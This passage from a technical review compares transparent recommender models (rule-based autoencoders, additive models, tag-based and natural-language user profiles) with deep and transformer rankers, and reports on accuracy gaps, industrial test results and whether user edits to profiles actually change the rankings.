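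A transparent model would need the content described by named labels, such as "courtroom drama" or "slow pace". People can assign these labels by hand, or a network can assign them and pass them to a readable formula. If a network assigns them, a person can follow the calculation from the labels to the score but not from the film to the labels. Labels also leave out anything nobody thought to name, such as a visual style that appeals to certain viewers. Steck and colleagues list images, text and video among the inputs that deep learning makes usable, but they don't report how much accuracy each one adds.

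### More data and larger models

In *SORT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how a ranking transformer for the shopping site AliExpress improves with scale. Their training data covered 9 billion displays of items to 50 million users. The smallest version of SORT had an AUC of 0.7465 for predicting clicks, while the largest, which needs 47 times as much computation, reached 0.7536. Adding data improved accuracy more steeply than lengthening users' histories or enlarging the model.

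The training method mattered more than model size. An ordinary transformer trained from scratch had an AUC of only 0.7175. Training item embeddings to predict the next item in each history, then keeping them fixed while training the ranker, raised the AUC to 0.7456. That gain was about four times the gain from enlarging SORT.

At Netflix, improving the inputs also helped more than enlarging the model. Making GenPage 7.5 times larger reduced its loss (the error it is trained to minimize) on held-out data by about 1.3%, while adding and refining information about the user reduced it by about 6.9%. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, but their results are consistent with the company's earlier finding that deep models did well when they were given more information. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025) reports that scaling up improved results significantly,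 although the version deployed on a music platform had only 126 million parameters.

Transparent models also benefit from more data, because extra clicks make the weights of rare feature combinations more reliable. Google trained Wide & Deep, including its linear part, on more than 500 billion examples. But a linear model with a fixed list of features stops improving once its weights are accurate. It then needs new features or combinations, and each one makes the model take longer to read. A larger network can find more patterns in the same inputs without these additions.

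### Industrial results from 2025 and 2026

Large platforms are now replacing older deep rankers with transformers and generative models. At Netflix, *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) turned each member's history into text and used a language model to rank the catalogue. On recorded data, its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the right item) was 1.6% higher than that of a mature production ranker that used thousands of hand-made features. In a four-week live test on about 10% of traffic, the company's core metric rose by 0.006%, a statistically significant gain. The two percentages measure different things, but they show that an offline gain is a poor guide to the size of a live one.

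Other reports cover online shops and video. *TGR* (2026) describes CCFormer, a ranker at the Chinese technology company Tencent, and *LazFormer* (2026) describes one for a large shopping platform. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) presents HERO, a generative recommender on the homepage of the shopping site 1688. *DeGRe* (2026) presents a model that re-ranks lists on Taobao Flash Shopping. These are the live results:

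| System | Source | Baseline | Live change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | Wang and colleagues | Conventional deep ranker | Orders +7.47%, sales value +8.65% |
| LazFormer | *LazFormer* | Three-layer transformer | Orders +3.38%, sales value +9.85% |
| CCFormer (one video service) | *TGR* | Long-tuned deep ranker | Click-through rate +3.57%, watch time +1.29% |
| GenPage | Wang and colleagues | Netflix's multi-stage system | Core engagement +0.24% |
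| GenRec | Li and colleagues | Netflix's production ranker | Core metric +0.006% |
| HERO | *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* | Existing generative recommender | Sales value +3.41% |
| DeGRe | *DeGRe* | PRM, an older neural re-ranker | Orders +1.0%, sales value +2.99% |

The percentages can't be ranked against one another, because the platforms, metrics and baselines all differ. Even on one platform, the result can depend on the metric. When *MetaStrategy* (2026) tested a language model that generates executable ranking strategies, the value of transactions rose by 2.83%, but their number didn't change significantly.

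None of these companies reported a live test against a well-tuned transparent model with the same features. Neither did *OneRank* (2026), from the shopping platform Shopee, which used an optimized transformer as its baseline, or *GEMs* (2026), from the video platform Kuaishou, which used another generative model. In its test, HERO beat a "traditional non-generative recommender" by 25.3% in sales value, but that label could describe a logistic regression or most deep recommenders of the past decade. SORT's offline tests didn't include a transparent model either, since they compared it only with transformers and their close relatives.

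The size of the live accuracy gap on these platforms is therefore unknown. If a new deep model produces 110 orders in the time the old one produces 105, the company reports a gain of 4.8%, but it has not measured how many orders a transparent model would have produced. The new model's lead would be 10% if the best transparent model had produced 100 orders, but only 1.9% if a transparent model with up-to-date features had produced 108.

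Some of the reported gains may also come from longer user histories, which might help a transparent model too. LazFormer had more layers than its baseline as well as longer histories, and the baseline for GEMs was given only each user's latest 256 interactions. Google's test makes it plausible that deep models have a real advantage on large platforms with many features, but the test is ten years old, and both kinds of model have improved since.

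Comparing transparent and deep rankers at Netflix may become harder. Netflix's older ranker relied on thousands of features that engineers had designed, and a transparent model could use many of them. GenRec and GenPage work mostly from members' histories instead, which saves engineers a lot of work. If Netflix stops maintaining the old features, anyone who wants to test a transparent ranker there will have to rebuild them first.

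## Logical rules and additive models trained on recommendation data

A linear item-to-item model adds up separate weights, so it can't make a suggestion that suits only someone who bought both a tent and a baby carrier. Logical rules can represent such combinations. Additive models keep the sum but replace each feature's single weight with a curve. Engineers can train rules and additive models much as they train neural networks, by gradually adjusting thousands of numbers to reduce error, but the result is a list of rules or a set of plots.

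### A rule-based autoencoder, step by step

*A Logical-Rule Autoencoder for Interpretable Recommendations* (Pan, Wei and Zhu, 2026) describes a model called LIA. It checks a user's row of the interaction matrix against a set of learned rules about items, instead of compressing the row into unlabeled numbers as other autoencoders do.

Each rule has one weight between −1 and 1 for every item in the catalogue. A weight above 0.5 means "the user has this item", and a weight below −0.5 means "the user doesn't have this item". The rule doesn't include items with weights in between. One more learned number, the gate, determines how the conditions combine. If the gate is positive, the rule is an AND, which is true only when every condition holds. Otherwise it is an OR, which is true when at least one condition holds.

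A rule's output is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A linear layer then adds up the rules:

score of item *j* = *b*<sub>j</sub> + the sum of *W*<sub>jk</sub> over every rule *k* that is true

Here *W*<sub>jk</sub> is the learned weight from rule *k* to item *j*, and *b*<sub>j</sub> is a constant for the item. In Pan and colleagues' illustration, LIA scores item 1042 for user 42. One true rule, "has item 5, or lacks item 12, or has item 23, or has item 47", adds 0.82 to the score, and another, "has item 78, or lacks item 56", subtracts 0.55, for a total of +0.27.

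Such rules are hard to train because their outputs jump between 0 and 1. A small change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, which gives the training algorithm no direction in which to adjust the weight. LIA pairs each rule with a continuous stand-in that takes values from 0 to 1 and matches AND and OR exactly when its inputs and weights are all 0 or 1. During training, the strict rules make the predictions, but the algorithm uses the slope of the stand-in to adjust the weights and gates. If an item's weight rises from 0.48 to 0.52, the item joins the rule. The finished model needs only the strict rules, so people can read the exact rules that produce its scores.

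In one published case from MovieLens 1M, LIA recommended *The Green Mile* to a user. An AND rule with a weight of 0.87 required *The Shawshank Redemption*, *Schindler's List* and *Forrest Gump*. An OR rule with a weight of 0.72 required any one of *The Shawshank Redemption*, *The Godfather*, *Schindler's List* or *Goodfellas*. EASE could not represent the AND rule.

Rules that involve missing items are harder to interpret. The average film in MovieLens 1M appears in 4.47% of users' histories. If items 12 and 56 in the illustration are about that popular, over 90% of users lack both, so both rules are true for them and they all get the same +0.27. The two rules are then little help in understanding user 42. The first rule matters mainly for the few people who have item 12 and none of the other three, because they lose the 0.82. LIA deletes rules that are true for everyone or no one, but it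 keeps a rule that is true for 95% of users.

### How accurate the rules are

These are LIA's NDCG@20 scores, with interactions as the only input. The variational autoencoder is Liang and colleagues' 2018 design.

| | MovieLens 100K | MovieLens 1M | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 0.3484 | 0.3058 | 0.0747 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.3394 | 0.3102 | 0.0951 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.3532 | 0.3227 | 0.0953 |
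| LIA | 0.3578 | 0.3263 | 0.0982 |
| LIA without the learned gate | 0.3129 | 0.2718 | 0.0580 |
| **Accuracy gap (deep − LIA)** | **−0.0046** | **−0.0036** | **−0.0029** |

LIA leads the best deep model by 1% to 3%. Pan and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs, so some of these leads could be due to chance. The datasets are also small, and the largest has 12,171 users and 9,252 items.

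A bigger problem is that Pan and colleagues chose only three competitors, none of them a linear item-to-item model such as EASE, which came close to or beat the same autoencoder in Steck's tests. They don't explain how they tuned the three. They also write that nearest-neighbour methods are less accurate than modern neural recommenders, but they didn't test any nearest-neighbour method, and Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues often found the opposite. The results make it plausible that readable rules can match a 2018 deep model on small datasets, but they don't show that rules are more accurate than simpler transparent models or as accurate as newer deep ones.

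LIA's accuracy depends on the gate. When the researchers fixed half the rules as AND and half as OR, NDCG@20 fell by 12.5% on MovieLens 100K, 16.7% on MovieLens 1M and 40.9% on Yelp, which put LIA below matrix factorization on all three. The drop may have been largest on Yelp because its data is so sparse. An average Yelp business appears in only 0.38% of histories, so an AND of several businesses is almost never true, and a model forced to use many such rules wastes them. Pan and colleagues don't report what share of rules the trained gates set to AND, which would help test this explanation.

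They also tried between 500 and 10,000 rules on MovieLens 1M and got the best accuracy with 2,000. They describe a set of this size as concise enough for people to inspect. Reading it at a minute per rule would take about 33 hours, and the reader would still have 7.4 million weights linking rules to films to examine.

LIA could still be transparent in the way EASE is, if a person can follow each score. That depends on how many rules are true for a typical user and how many conditions each rule has, and Pan and colleagues report neither. A LIA score could be a sum of up to 2,000 terms, far more than an EASE score has for a user with a short history.

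Tsetlin machines, introduced in 2018, are another way to learn rules. Small automata decide whether to include each feature in an AND rule, and the rules vote for or against an item. *A Comparison Between Tsetlin Machines and Deep Neural Networks* (Borgersen, Goodwin and Sharma, 2022) tested one on H&M purchases using mean average precision (MAP), which, like NDCG, gives more credit for relevant items near the top. The Tsetlin machine had a MAP@12 of 0.0449, against 0.0291 for a neural network and 0.0368 for boosted trees. However, the researchers suspect that a bug lowered the network's score, and the network was slightly ahead on MAP@1 (0.0219 to 0.0215).

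The test covered only 400 items, and the machine ran out of memory on the full catalogue. The machine also isn't easy to read. The rules supporting one frequently predicted item contain 234 ordinary conditions and 2,917 negated ones, and some features are unreadable embedding values from matrix factorization.

### Curves instead of weights

Logistic regression gives price a single weight, so an extra £10 always changes the total by the same amount. A generalized additive model (GAM) learns a curve for each feature instead, and the curve can rise, fall or level off. Many versions also include a few terms that depend on two features at once:

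score = *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*<sub>n</sub>(*x*<sub>n</sub>) + the sum of *f*<sub>ij</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>j</sub>) over the chosen pairs

Each *f*<sub>i</sub> can be drawn as a line on a plot, and each *f*<sub>ij</sub> as a heatmap. To predict clicks, the model converts the sum to a probability, as logistic regression does.

Suppose a travel site ranks two hotels by price and distance from the centre. The price curve gives Hotel A +0.4 for costing £90, and the distance curve gives it −0.3 for being 4 km away, so it scores 0.1. Hotel B gets −0.2 for costing £150 and +0.5 for being 0.5 km away, so it scores 0.3 and ranks first. If the model also had a pair term that added 0.4 for cheap hotels outside the centre, A would score 0.5 and overtake B. An engineer who disagreed with this ranking could see which term caused it.

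Engineers can fit each curve with a small neural network or with boosted trees, a sequence of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The model stays transparent even with neural networks, because each network has only one input and a plot of its output against that input shows everything it does.

Personal recommendations need something more. A curve for the user's age adds the same amount to every hotel on the list, so it can't change their order. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models*, solved this by letting information about the user or the visit set the importance of each curve:

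score = *w*₁(*q*) *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>(*q*) *f*<sub>n</sub>(*x*<sub>n</sub>)

Here *q* is the context, such as the user's region, and each *w* is a sum of readable terms, one per context feature. If people in one region care more about distance, the model can double the weight of the distance curve for them. The Google researchers tested this on visits to the Chrome Web Store, using clicks and installations to mark relevant items. Adding region, language and the path of the visit raised NDCG@10 from 0.3893 to 0.4284.

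### Additive models for ranking

Zhuang and colleagues compared their additive model with a deep network only on Microsoft web-search data, so the accuracy gap on the Chrome Web Store data is unknown. *ILMART* (Lucchese, Nardini and colleagues, 2022) later tested additive models made of boosted trees on the same search data. Each page in the search data has 136 features, including PageRank and click counts.

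| Model | Tested by | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural curves, trained to predict relevance grades | Zhuang and colleagues | 0.3654 |
| Neural curves, trained for ranking | Zhuang and colleagues | 0.4509 |
| Deep network | Zhuang and colleagues | 0.4731 |
| Neural curves, trained for ranking | Lucchese and colleagues | 0.4573 |
| Boosted curves, no pairs | Lucchese and colleagues | 0.4705 |
| Boosted curves with 46 pairs | Lucchese and colleagues | 0.4955 |
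| Boosted trees without restrictions | Lucchese and colleagues | about 0.52 |

In Zhuang and colleagues' test, the deep network scored 0.022 higher than an additive model trained for ranking. That additive model in turn scored 0.086 higher, a gap nearly four times as large, than the same kind of model trained to predict each page's relevance grade. An engineer who used the standard additive model would therefore have measured an accuracy gap of 0.108 and might have attributed all of it to transparency.

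ILMART first trains trees that may each use only one feature. It then allows two features per tree and notes which pairs the algorithm picks first. Finally, it discards those two-feature trees and trains new ones on the chosen pairs alone. The version with pairs contains 1,365 trees, but since each uses at most two features, they can be combined into 79 curves and 46 heatmaps, which a person could look through in an afternoon.

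This additive model scored 0.022 higher than Zhuang and colleagues' deep network, so it is probably more accurate on this data. The two set-ups weren't identical, and the neural additive model scored 0.006 higher in the later test than in the original, but that difference is too small to explain the whole lead. This additive model still trails unrestricted boosted trees by more than 0.02, though thousands of those trees together are as hard to follow as a deep model.

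The pairs raised NDCG@10 by 0.025 on this dataset, and the first few contributed most of that. But they make the model harder to read, because a person who wants to see how price affects a hotel's score must look at the price curve and every heatmap that includes price. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes a compromise called CALM, which draws several curves for a feature and uses simple conditions to choose between them. In bike-rental data, for example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days, with peaks at commuting times, and another for days off. These curves closed 83% of the gap in error between a model with no pairs and one with them. In a study with 25 participants, people answered questions more accurately from CALM's plots than from heatmaps. CALM's tests used ordinary tabular data, so its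 accuracy as a recommender is unknown.

### Click prediction and film ratings

*NODE-GAM* (2021) tested additive models on advertising clicks and on search data from Microsoft and Yahoo. These are error measures, so lower is better:

| | Best additive, no pairs | Best additive, with pairs | Deep network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks (share of wrong predictions) | 0.3328 | 0.3297 | 0.3312 | 0.3334 |
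| Microsoft (squared error) | 0.5821 | 0.5618 | 0.5570 | 0.5544 |
| Yahoo (squared error) | 0.6082 | 0.5807 | 0.5692 | 0.5420 |

The additive model with feature pairs made slightly fewer mistakes on the click data than either opaque model, and it was slightly worse than both on the search data. It did much worse on a physics dataset, where its error rate was 25.7% and the deep network's was 21.0%, probably because the answer depends on combinations of three or more features.

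Results on the Criteo and Avazu advertising data are less favourable. *Open Benchmarking for Click-Through Rate Prediction* divided Criteo's numerical features into ranges before training, so its logistic regression learned a separate weight for each range. These weights form a step function for each feature, making the model additive without pairwise interactions. Its AUC was more than 0.02 below that of the best deep model. A second setting, with longer embeddings and more of the rare values, gave almost the same gaps, 0.0208 on Criteo and 0.0199 on Avazu.

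Pair terms would probably close part of these gaps, as factorization machines did, but a heatmap for two columns with 100,000 values each would have 10 billion cells. That is too many for anyone to read, and most would have no training data. Additive models work best with a moderate number of features such as price, distance and rating, and much less well with columns of device or advertisement identifiers.

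Guo, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Recommendation Systems by Generalized Additive Models with Manifest and Latent Interactions*, built an additive model specifically for recommendation. Their model, GAMMLI, learns curves for user features and item features, then pair terms that combine one of each, such as age and genre. These pair terms make the ranking personal. Finally, it fits a small matrix factorization to whatever the readable terms failed to predict. They tested it on film ratings, purchases of bank products, and university admissions:

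| | MovieLens 1M (error in stars, lower is better) | Santander bank (AUC) | Admissions (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMMLI | 0.9187 | 0.9954 | 0.7486 |
| DeepFM (deep) | 0.8578 | 0.9899 | 0.7207 |
| Boosted trees | 1.0622 | 0.9947 | 0.7780 |

GAMMLI beat the deep model on two datasets but clearly lost to it on MovieLens, a film dataset. The named features there were gender, age, occupation and genre, which leave out most of what makes a person like a particular film. The two wins are weak evidence, because Guo and colleagues tuned GAMMLI extensively and left most of the competitors' settings at their defaults.

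GAMMLI also isn't fully transparent. On the admissions data, the matrix factorization accounted for 41% of the variation in the model's output. Guo and colleagues make that part easier to describe by grouping similar users and items, but a group's average embedding is still a list of numbers without labels. The readable terms help with students or universities absent from the training data, for which GAMMLI had an AUC of 0.7301, compared with 0.6654 for DeepFM.

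### What benchmarks on tabular data can show

Much of the evidence for additive models comes from tables in which each row is a patient, a loan or a house and each column has a clear meaning. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, evaluated a new generation of additive models on such data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the benchmark of readable models published in January 2026, calls their results strong evidence against the supposed trade-off, but notes that the study used a narrow selection of datasets.

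*NODE-GAM* reports a similar result. On eight medium-sized datasets, its additive model with feature pairs had an average rank of 3.2 among nine models, ahead of boosted trees (3.9) and a deep network (4.5). *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when datasets are small, but lose accuracy when complicated combinations of features matter. It adds that boosted trees generally beat deep networks on such data. Matching a deep network on tabular data is therefore less impressive than matching one on photographs or text.

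The much larger 2026 benchmark compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 with a number to predict and 79 with a yes/no answer. Explainable boosting machines, which are additive models made of boosted trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting numbers. For yes/no answers, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't reliably indicate which to choose. Predicting a click is a yes/no problem, so an engineer who wants a readable click model should probably try several methods. Methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train. The benchmark includes no deep networks or other black boxes, so it can't show whether interpretable models are less accurate.

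These results apply best to the later stages of a recommender, where a model orders a few hundred candidates using features that engineers have already defined. A hotel site's ranking data, for example, is structured much like a table of house sales. The results on web-search data are more relevant than most tabular benchmarks because they measure ranking directly.

Additive models are much less suited to an interaction matrix of zeros and ones. A curve over two values is a single weight, so an additive model trained on the matrix is a linear item-to-item model, and the flexible curves that help on house prices add nothing. Terms for pairs of items would let the model express more, but a catalogue of 20,000 items has about 200 million pairs, and the model would need a separate set of weights for each item it scores. LIA avoids this by learning a few thousand combinations and sharing them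 across all the items, but nobody has published a test of whether that makes it more accurate than EASE.

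## Recommendations made through readable profiles and graph paths

People can read rules and additive models because they can follow the arithmetic. Other designs leave much of the arithmetic to a neural network or a matrix factorization, but make the prediction pass through something readable, such as product features, tags, a written description of the user's tastes, or a chain of facts. If a shop describes a customer as "likes quiet keyboards and long battery life", the customer can check the description and correct it. But a taste missing from the description can't affect the ranking.

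### Product features taken from reviews

Matrix factorization describes users and items with unnamed factors. *Explicit factor models for explainable recommendation based on phrase-level sentiment analysis* (2014) proposed using reviews to name these factors. The method extracts features such as "battery" from reviews, along with each reviewer's opinion of them. According to Zhang and Chen, it aligns the model's factors with these features.

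The model builds one table of how much each user cares about each feature, based on how often the user mentions it. A second table holds the quality of each item on each feature, based on what reviewers wrote. Most cells are blank, so the model factorizes both tables together with the star ratings to estimate the missing values. It then scores an item for a user:

score = *α* × (sum of importance × quality over the user's top *k* features) / (*k* × *N*) + (1 − *α*) × predicted rating

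Here *N* is the highest possible rating and *α* is the weight on the readable part. Suppose a user's top two features are battery (importance 5) and screen (4), and a phone has a quality of 4 on battery and 3 on screen. With *N* = 5, the readable part is (5 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(2 × 5) = 3.2. If the predicted rating is 4.1 and *α* is 0.8, the score is 0.8 × 3.2 + 0.2 × 4.1 = 3.38.

An explanation such as "you care about battery life, and this phone does well on it" is true of the readable part of the model. But even in this early design, the predicted rating also depends on hidden factors that match no feature and so can't be read.

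In offline tests, the model predicted ratings and ranked items better than competing methods, most of which didn't use the review text. The live test, which recommended phones sold by the Chinese retailer JD.com, compared ways of explaining recommendations, not models for ranking them. People clicked on 4.34% of recommendations that came with feature-based reasons, 3.22% of those labelled "people also viewed", and 3.20% of those with no reason. The live test therefore doesn't measure whether using readable features reduces accuracy.

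*Explainable Recommendation via Multi-Task Learning in Opinionated Text Data* (2018) extends the idea to the phrases people use to describe features. It factorizes users, items, features and opinion phrases together, which allows more specific explanations. However, it represents each feature by a list of unnamed numbers, so the model no longer calculates with the named features themselves.

### Users as weighted sets of tags

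In *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation*, Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan (2019) asked how much accuracy a recommender must give up to be both transparent and open to correction. Their model describes a user only by weights on tags such as "science fiction". Ratings are scaled from −1 to 1, and a tag's weight is the user's average rating of items with that tag.

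Single tags are crude, so the model also uses pairs:

weight of (*a*, *b*) = average rating of items with both tags − weight of *a*

Suppose someone rates four science-fiction films −0.8, −0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, and the last two are about space exploration. The weight of "science fiction" is the average of the four ratings, −0.1. The two space films average 0.5, so the weight of the pair "science fiction" and "space exploration" is 0.5 − (−0.1) = 0.6. The system can turn this into the sentence "You don't like science fiction unless it is about space exploration." Adding the two weights gives 0.5, the user's average for such films.

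If the user disagrees with a weight, they can set it to 1 or −1 or delete it, and the recommendations change at once. In an ordinary recommender, they might have to rerate dozens of films to get the same effect.

The model loses information in several ways. It treats a tag as either present or absent, so a film with one joke and a film full of them can both count as "comedy". It keeps only the statements most useful for describing the user. If two films have identical tags, the tag weights can't distinguish them, even if the people who love one usually hate the other.

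Balog and colleagues report that the model performs comparably to traditional collaborative filtering in a standard test, where users make no corrections. This suggests that the loss of accuracy can be small, but the traditional methods are not deep recommenders, so the result doesn't show how much less accurate the model is than those, if at all.

### Accuracy from a written profile alone

Tags limit users to a fixed vocabulary. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) argued for describing users in ordinary language instead. In a typical system, a language model reads a user's history and writes a paragraph about their tastes, and a second model uses the paragraph to score items. The second model is usually a neural network, so users can read their profile but can't follow how the system turns it into a score. These systems therefore aren't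 fully transparent.

*Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) reported that one such system, UPR, predicted ratings about as well as established recommenders. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, got similar results when they reran it. On Amazon film reviews, UPR's NDCG@10 was 0.945 and matrix factorization's was 0.948.

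But this test asked the models to order only items that the user had already chosen and reviewed. It was so easy that a plain popularity list scored 0.898. Mamie and van den Bergh then tried a harder test with 200 users, in which each model had to rank one item the user had chosen among 99 they had never interacted with. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| | Average position of the chosen item |
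|---|---|
| Matrix factorization trained to rank | 0.806 |
| Most popular items | 0.697 |
| Matrix factorization trained to predict ratings | 0.547 |
| UPR, given item titles | 0.542 |
| UPR, given titles and descriptions | 0.510 |

UPR did little or no better than chance. The written profile may not be the cause, since matrix factorization did almost as badly when it was trained to predict ratings. The training data contained only items that people had chosen, so neither model was trained on examples of a poor match between a user and an item.

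Systems trained to rank give a better idea of what text costs. Penaloza, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *TEARS*, had language models write summaries of about 170 words from up to 50 of a user's ratings. They trained a text encoder to turn each summary into an embedding close to the one that an ordinary autoencoder computes from the same ratings. The autoencoder's decoder can then score items from either embedding. These are NDCG@20 scores, with summaries by the language model Llama:

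| | MovieLens 1M | Netflix | Goodbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecVAE (embedding from ratings) | 0.264 | 0.540 | 0.176 |
| EASE | 0.277 | 0.518 | 0.180 |
| TEARS, text only | 0.272 | 0.509 | 0.160 |
| TEARS, text and embedding mixed | 0.282 | 0.544 | 0.179 |
| **Text only − RecVAE** | **+0.008** | **−0.031** | **−0.016** |

Text alone was more accurate than the deep autoencoder on MovieLens 1M but less accurate on the other two datasets. It was also less accurate than the linear model EASE on all three, even though EASE used the same ratings without a language model's knowledge of films and books. A company that wants both transparency and accuracy on data like this would therefore do better with EASE. The main reason to choose a written profile is that users can edit it.

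The summaries may contain little more than genres. When Penaloza and colleagues trained simpler versions without an autoencoder, a list of how often each genre appeared in a user's history scored higher than the summaries on Netflix (0.497 to 0.491) and Goodbooks (0.161 to 0.153), but slightly lower on MovieLens 1M.

A 2026 system called CCBR writes profiles from the items themselves. Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, had models describe clothing photographs, film trailers and songs, with all titles and artist names withheld. A language model then combined the descriptions into a profile of each user. They aligned the profiles with seven different collaborative filtering models, including EASE and the variational autoencoder of Liang and colleagues. These are the NDCG@100 scores for those two:

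| | H&M clothing | Songs | MovieLens 20M |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | 0.2621 | 0.4519 | 0.4909 |
| Text profile aligned with EASE | 0.2212 | 0.3271 | 0.4629 |
| Loss | 16% | 28% | 6% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.2244 | 0.3843 | 0.5148 |
| Text profile aligned with the autoencoder | 0.2106 | 0.3376 | 0.4964 |
| Loss | 6% | 12% | 4% |

The text version had a lower NDCG than the original model in all 21 combinations of model and dataset. Öncel and colleagues conclude that the profiles don't significantly reduce performance, which is hard to accept for a 28% loss. The loss was largest for songs, probably because a phrase such as "upbeat guitar music" fits thousands of the 31,046 songs, while click patterns can identify the few that listeners with similar taste also play.

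### Why mixing recovers accuracy

TEARS can combine its two embeddings:

combined embedding = *α* × text embedding + (1 − *α*) × ratings embedding

At *α* = 1, the recommendation depends only on the text, and at *α* = 0, only on the ratings. The table's results for mixing the two use whichever value of *α* worked best on separate validation data. Compared with text alone, mixing raised NDCG@20 by 0.010 on MovieLens 1M, 0.035 on Netflix and 0.019 on Goodbooks. The ratings embedding restores distinctions that the summary leaves out, such as which of two dark thrillers a person's fellow viewers preferred.

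But the user can't read or edit that embedding. Suppose a user deletes horror from their profile, and assume for simplicity that scores mix in the same proportions as embeddings. The text score for a horror film falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while its score from past ratings stays at 0.9. With *α* = 0.5, the combined score is 0.5. If the best comedy scores 0.4, the horror film still ranks first, and the user can't tell why from the edited profile.

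Penaloza and colleagues measured this trade-off by having a language model swap each user's favourite and least favourite genres in the summary. The edits had more effect as *α* rose, but accuracy was highest at a value between 0 and 1. A company that tunes *α* for accuracy will therefore reduce the effect of its users' edits. TEARS could instead let users choose *α*.

The gain from mixing doesn't always depend on the detail in the text. On Netflix, combining the ratings embedding with simple genre counts scored 0.542, almost the same as combining it with the summaries.

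### What an edit changes

Editing a profile tests whether the recommender uses it to calculate the ranking. If changing "loves crime films" to "loves romance films" leaves the ranking the same, the profile doesn't explain the ranking.

UPR largely fails this test. Mamie and van den Bergh changed a profile from romantic comedies to crime and mystery thrillers, then used UPR to predict ratings for 330 romance, action and crime films. Predicted ratings rose by an average of 0.07 stars, with no significant difference between genres. Crime films' share of the top 50 rose only from 28% to 30%, because raising every film's rating by about the same amount hardly changes their order. The model mostly used the profile to estimate how generously the user rates films.

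The researchers also changed the model's internal representation of the user directly. The probability that the user preferred crime films, as estimated by a simple classifier from this representation, rose from 6% to 100%, but the average rank of crime films moved by at most 0.2 places out of 330. So the representation contained the new preference, but it barely affected how the model ranked crime films. The researchers suggest training with a ranking objective and examples of items the user didn't choose.

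Editing a user's summary or profile changes the rankings of TEARS and CCBR, which were trained to reproduce users' choices. When Penaloza and colleagues replaced one sentence of a summary with themes from a film ranked between 100th and 500th, the film typically rose by tens of places. In CCBR, removing a genre from the profile reduced that genre's share of the top 20, and adding one increased it. Drama was hard to add or remove, probably because about half the films in the catalogue are labelled as dramas.

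Reducing a genre through text is harder than increasing it. In TEARS, the short instruction "less" followed by a genre tended to raise that genre in the recommendations because the text embedding responded to the genre's name, so the researchers had to subtract the embedding instead of adding it. CCBR responded consistently to "the user dislikes horror" only after training on profiles that included dislikes.

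Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, tested edits on 19 film genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies". For each of ten users per topic, they ranked 100 films, half of which matched the topic, before and after adding an instruction to the profile. They measured the change in AUC, here the probability that a matching film ranks above a non-matching one:

| | Request for more | Request for less |
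|---|---|---|
| Language model scores each film | +0.048 | −0.027 |
| Text embeddings compared | +0.064 | +0.047 |
| Language model, told which films match | +0.130 | −0.168 |

A user who asked the embedding system for fewer films on a topic got more of them. The language model moved films in the right direction, but only slightly. For "the dog dies", asking for fewer such films lowered AUC by only 0.001, which would not help someone trying to avoid them.

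The last row suggests that the main problem was missing information about the films. A short plot description may not mention the dog, so even a clear profile can't be matched to it. Zhou and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter language model, and a larger one would probably contain more information about the films.

A profile that looks right to the user can also produce poor recommendations. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music recommendation in which recommendation accuracy correlated only weakly with how well people thought their profile represented them.

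### Written instructions on Facebook and Instagram

On 13 October 2026, Meta announced Facebook controls that let people describe their interests in their own words. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) reports Meta as saying that recommendations can change within the same session, but that it combines the instructions with existing signals. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with later behaviour. Someone might read about an illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results, then ask the feed to drop the subject. If the system treats the request as one more signal, the subject may return the next time that person opens a related article.

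*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Meta's editable interests on Instagram and Facebook. A language model proposes interests from a person's recent activity, and the system checks each one against that person's history. The user sees some of the list and can add or suppress entries. The system stores these edits separately so that later guesses can't overwrite them. It then uses the interests to find extra candidates and adjust their ranking, while the existing rankers stay in place.

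People rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% were things they had viewed without being interested in them, the kind of mistake in Trattner's example.

The readable list of interests leaves out a lot. Requiring at least three supporting events for each interest raised the share of correct interests from 69.9% to 77.4%, but the list then covered only 28.7% of a reference profile, down from 46.2%. In a separate test, the deployed method could match only 54.4% of the events in people's histories to any interest on the list. A recommender that used only this list would lose information from nearly half of those events, which helps explain why Meta kept its other models.

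On average, people received a matching video the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added to the list. In a randomized test on a similar measure, removing the system's special handling of new interests lowered the rate by 33.5 percentage points. Finding extra candidate videos accounted for 13.7 points, reserving places at the top of the feed for 11.1, and raising ranking scores for 8.7, although this split depends on the order in which the researchers removed the parts. The gain from reserved places shows that an instruction sometimes has to bypass the ordinary ranking to have an effect.

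Suppressing an interest is less reliable. Adding a step that also demoted similar content made suppressed interests reappear 11.8% less often than with the existing filter alone, so that filter had evidently been letting some through despite the stored instruction to remove them.

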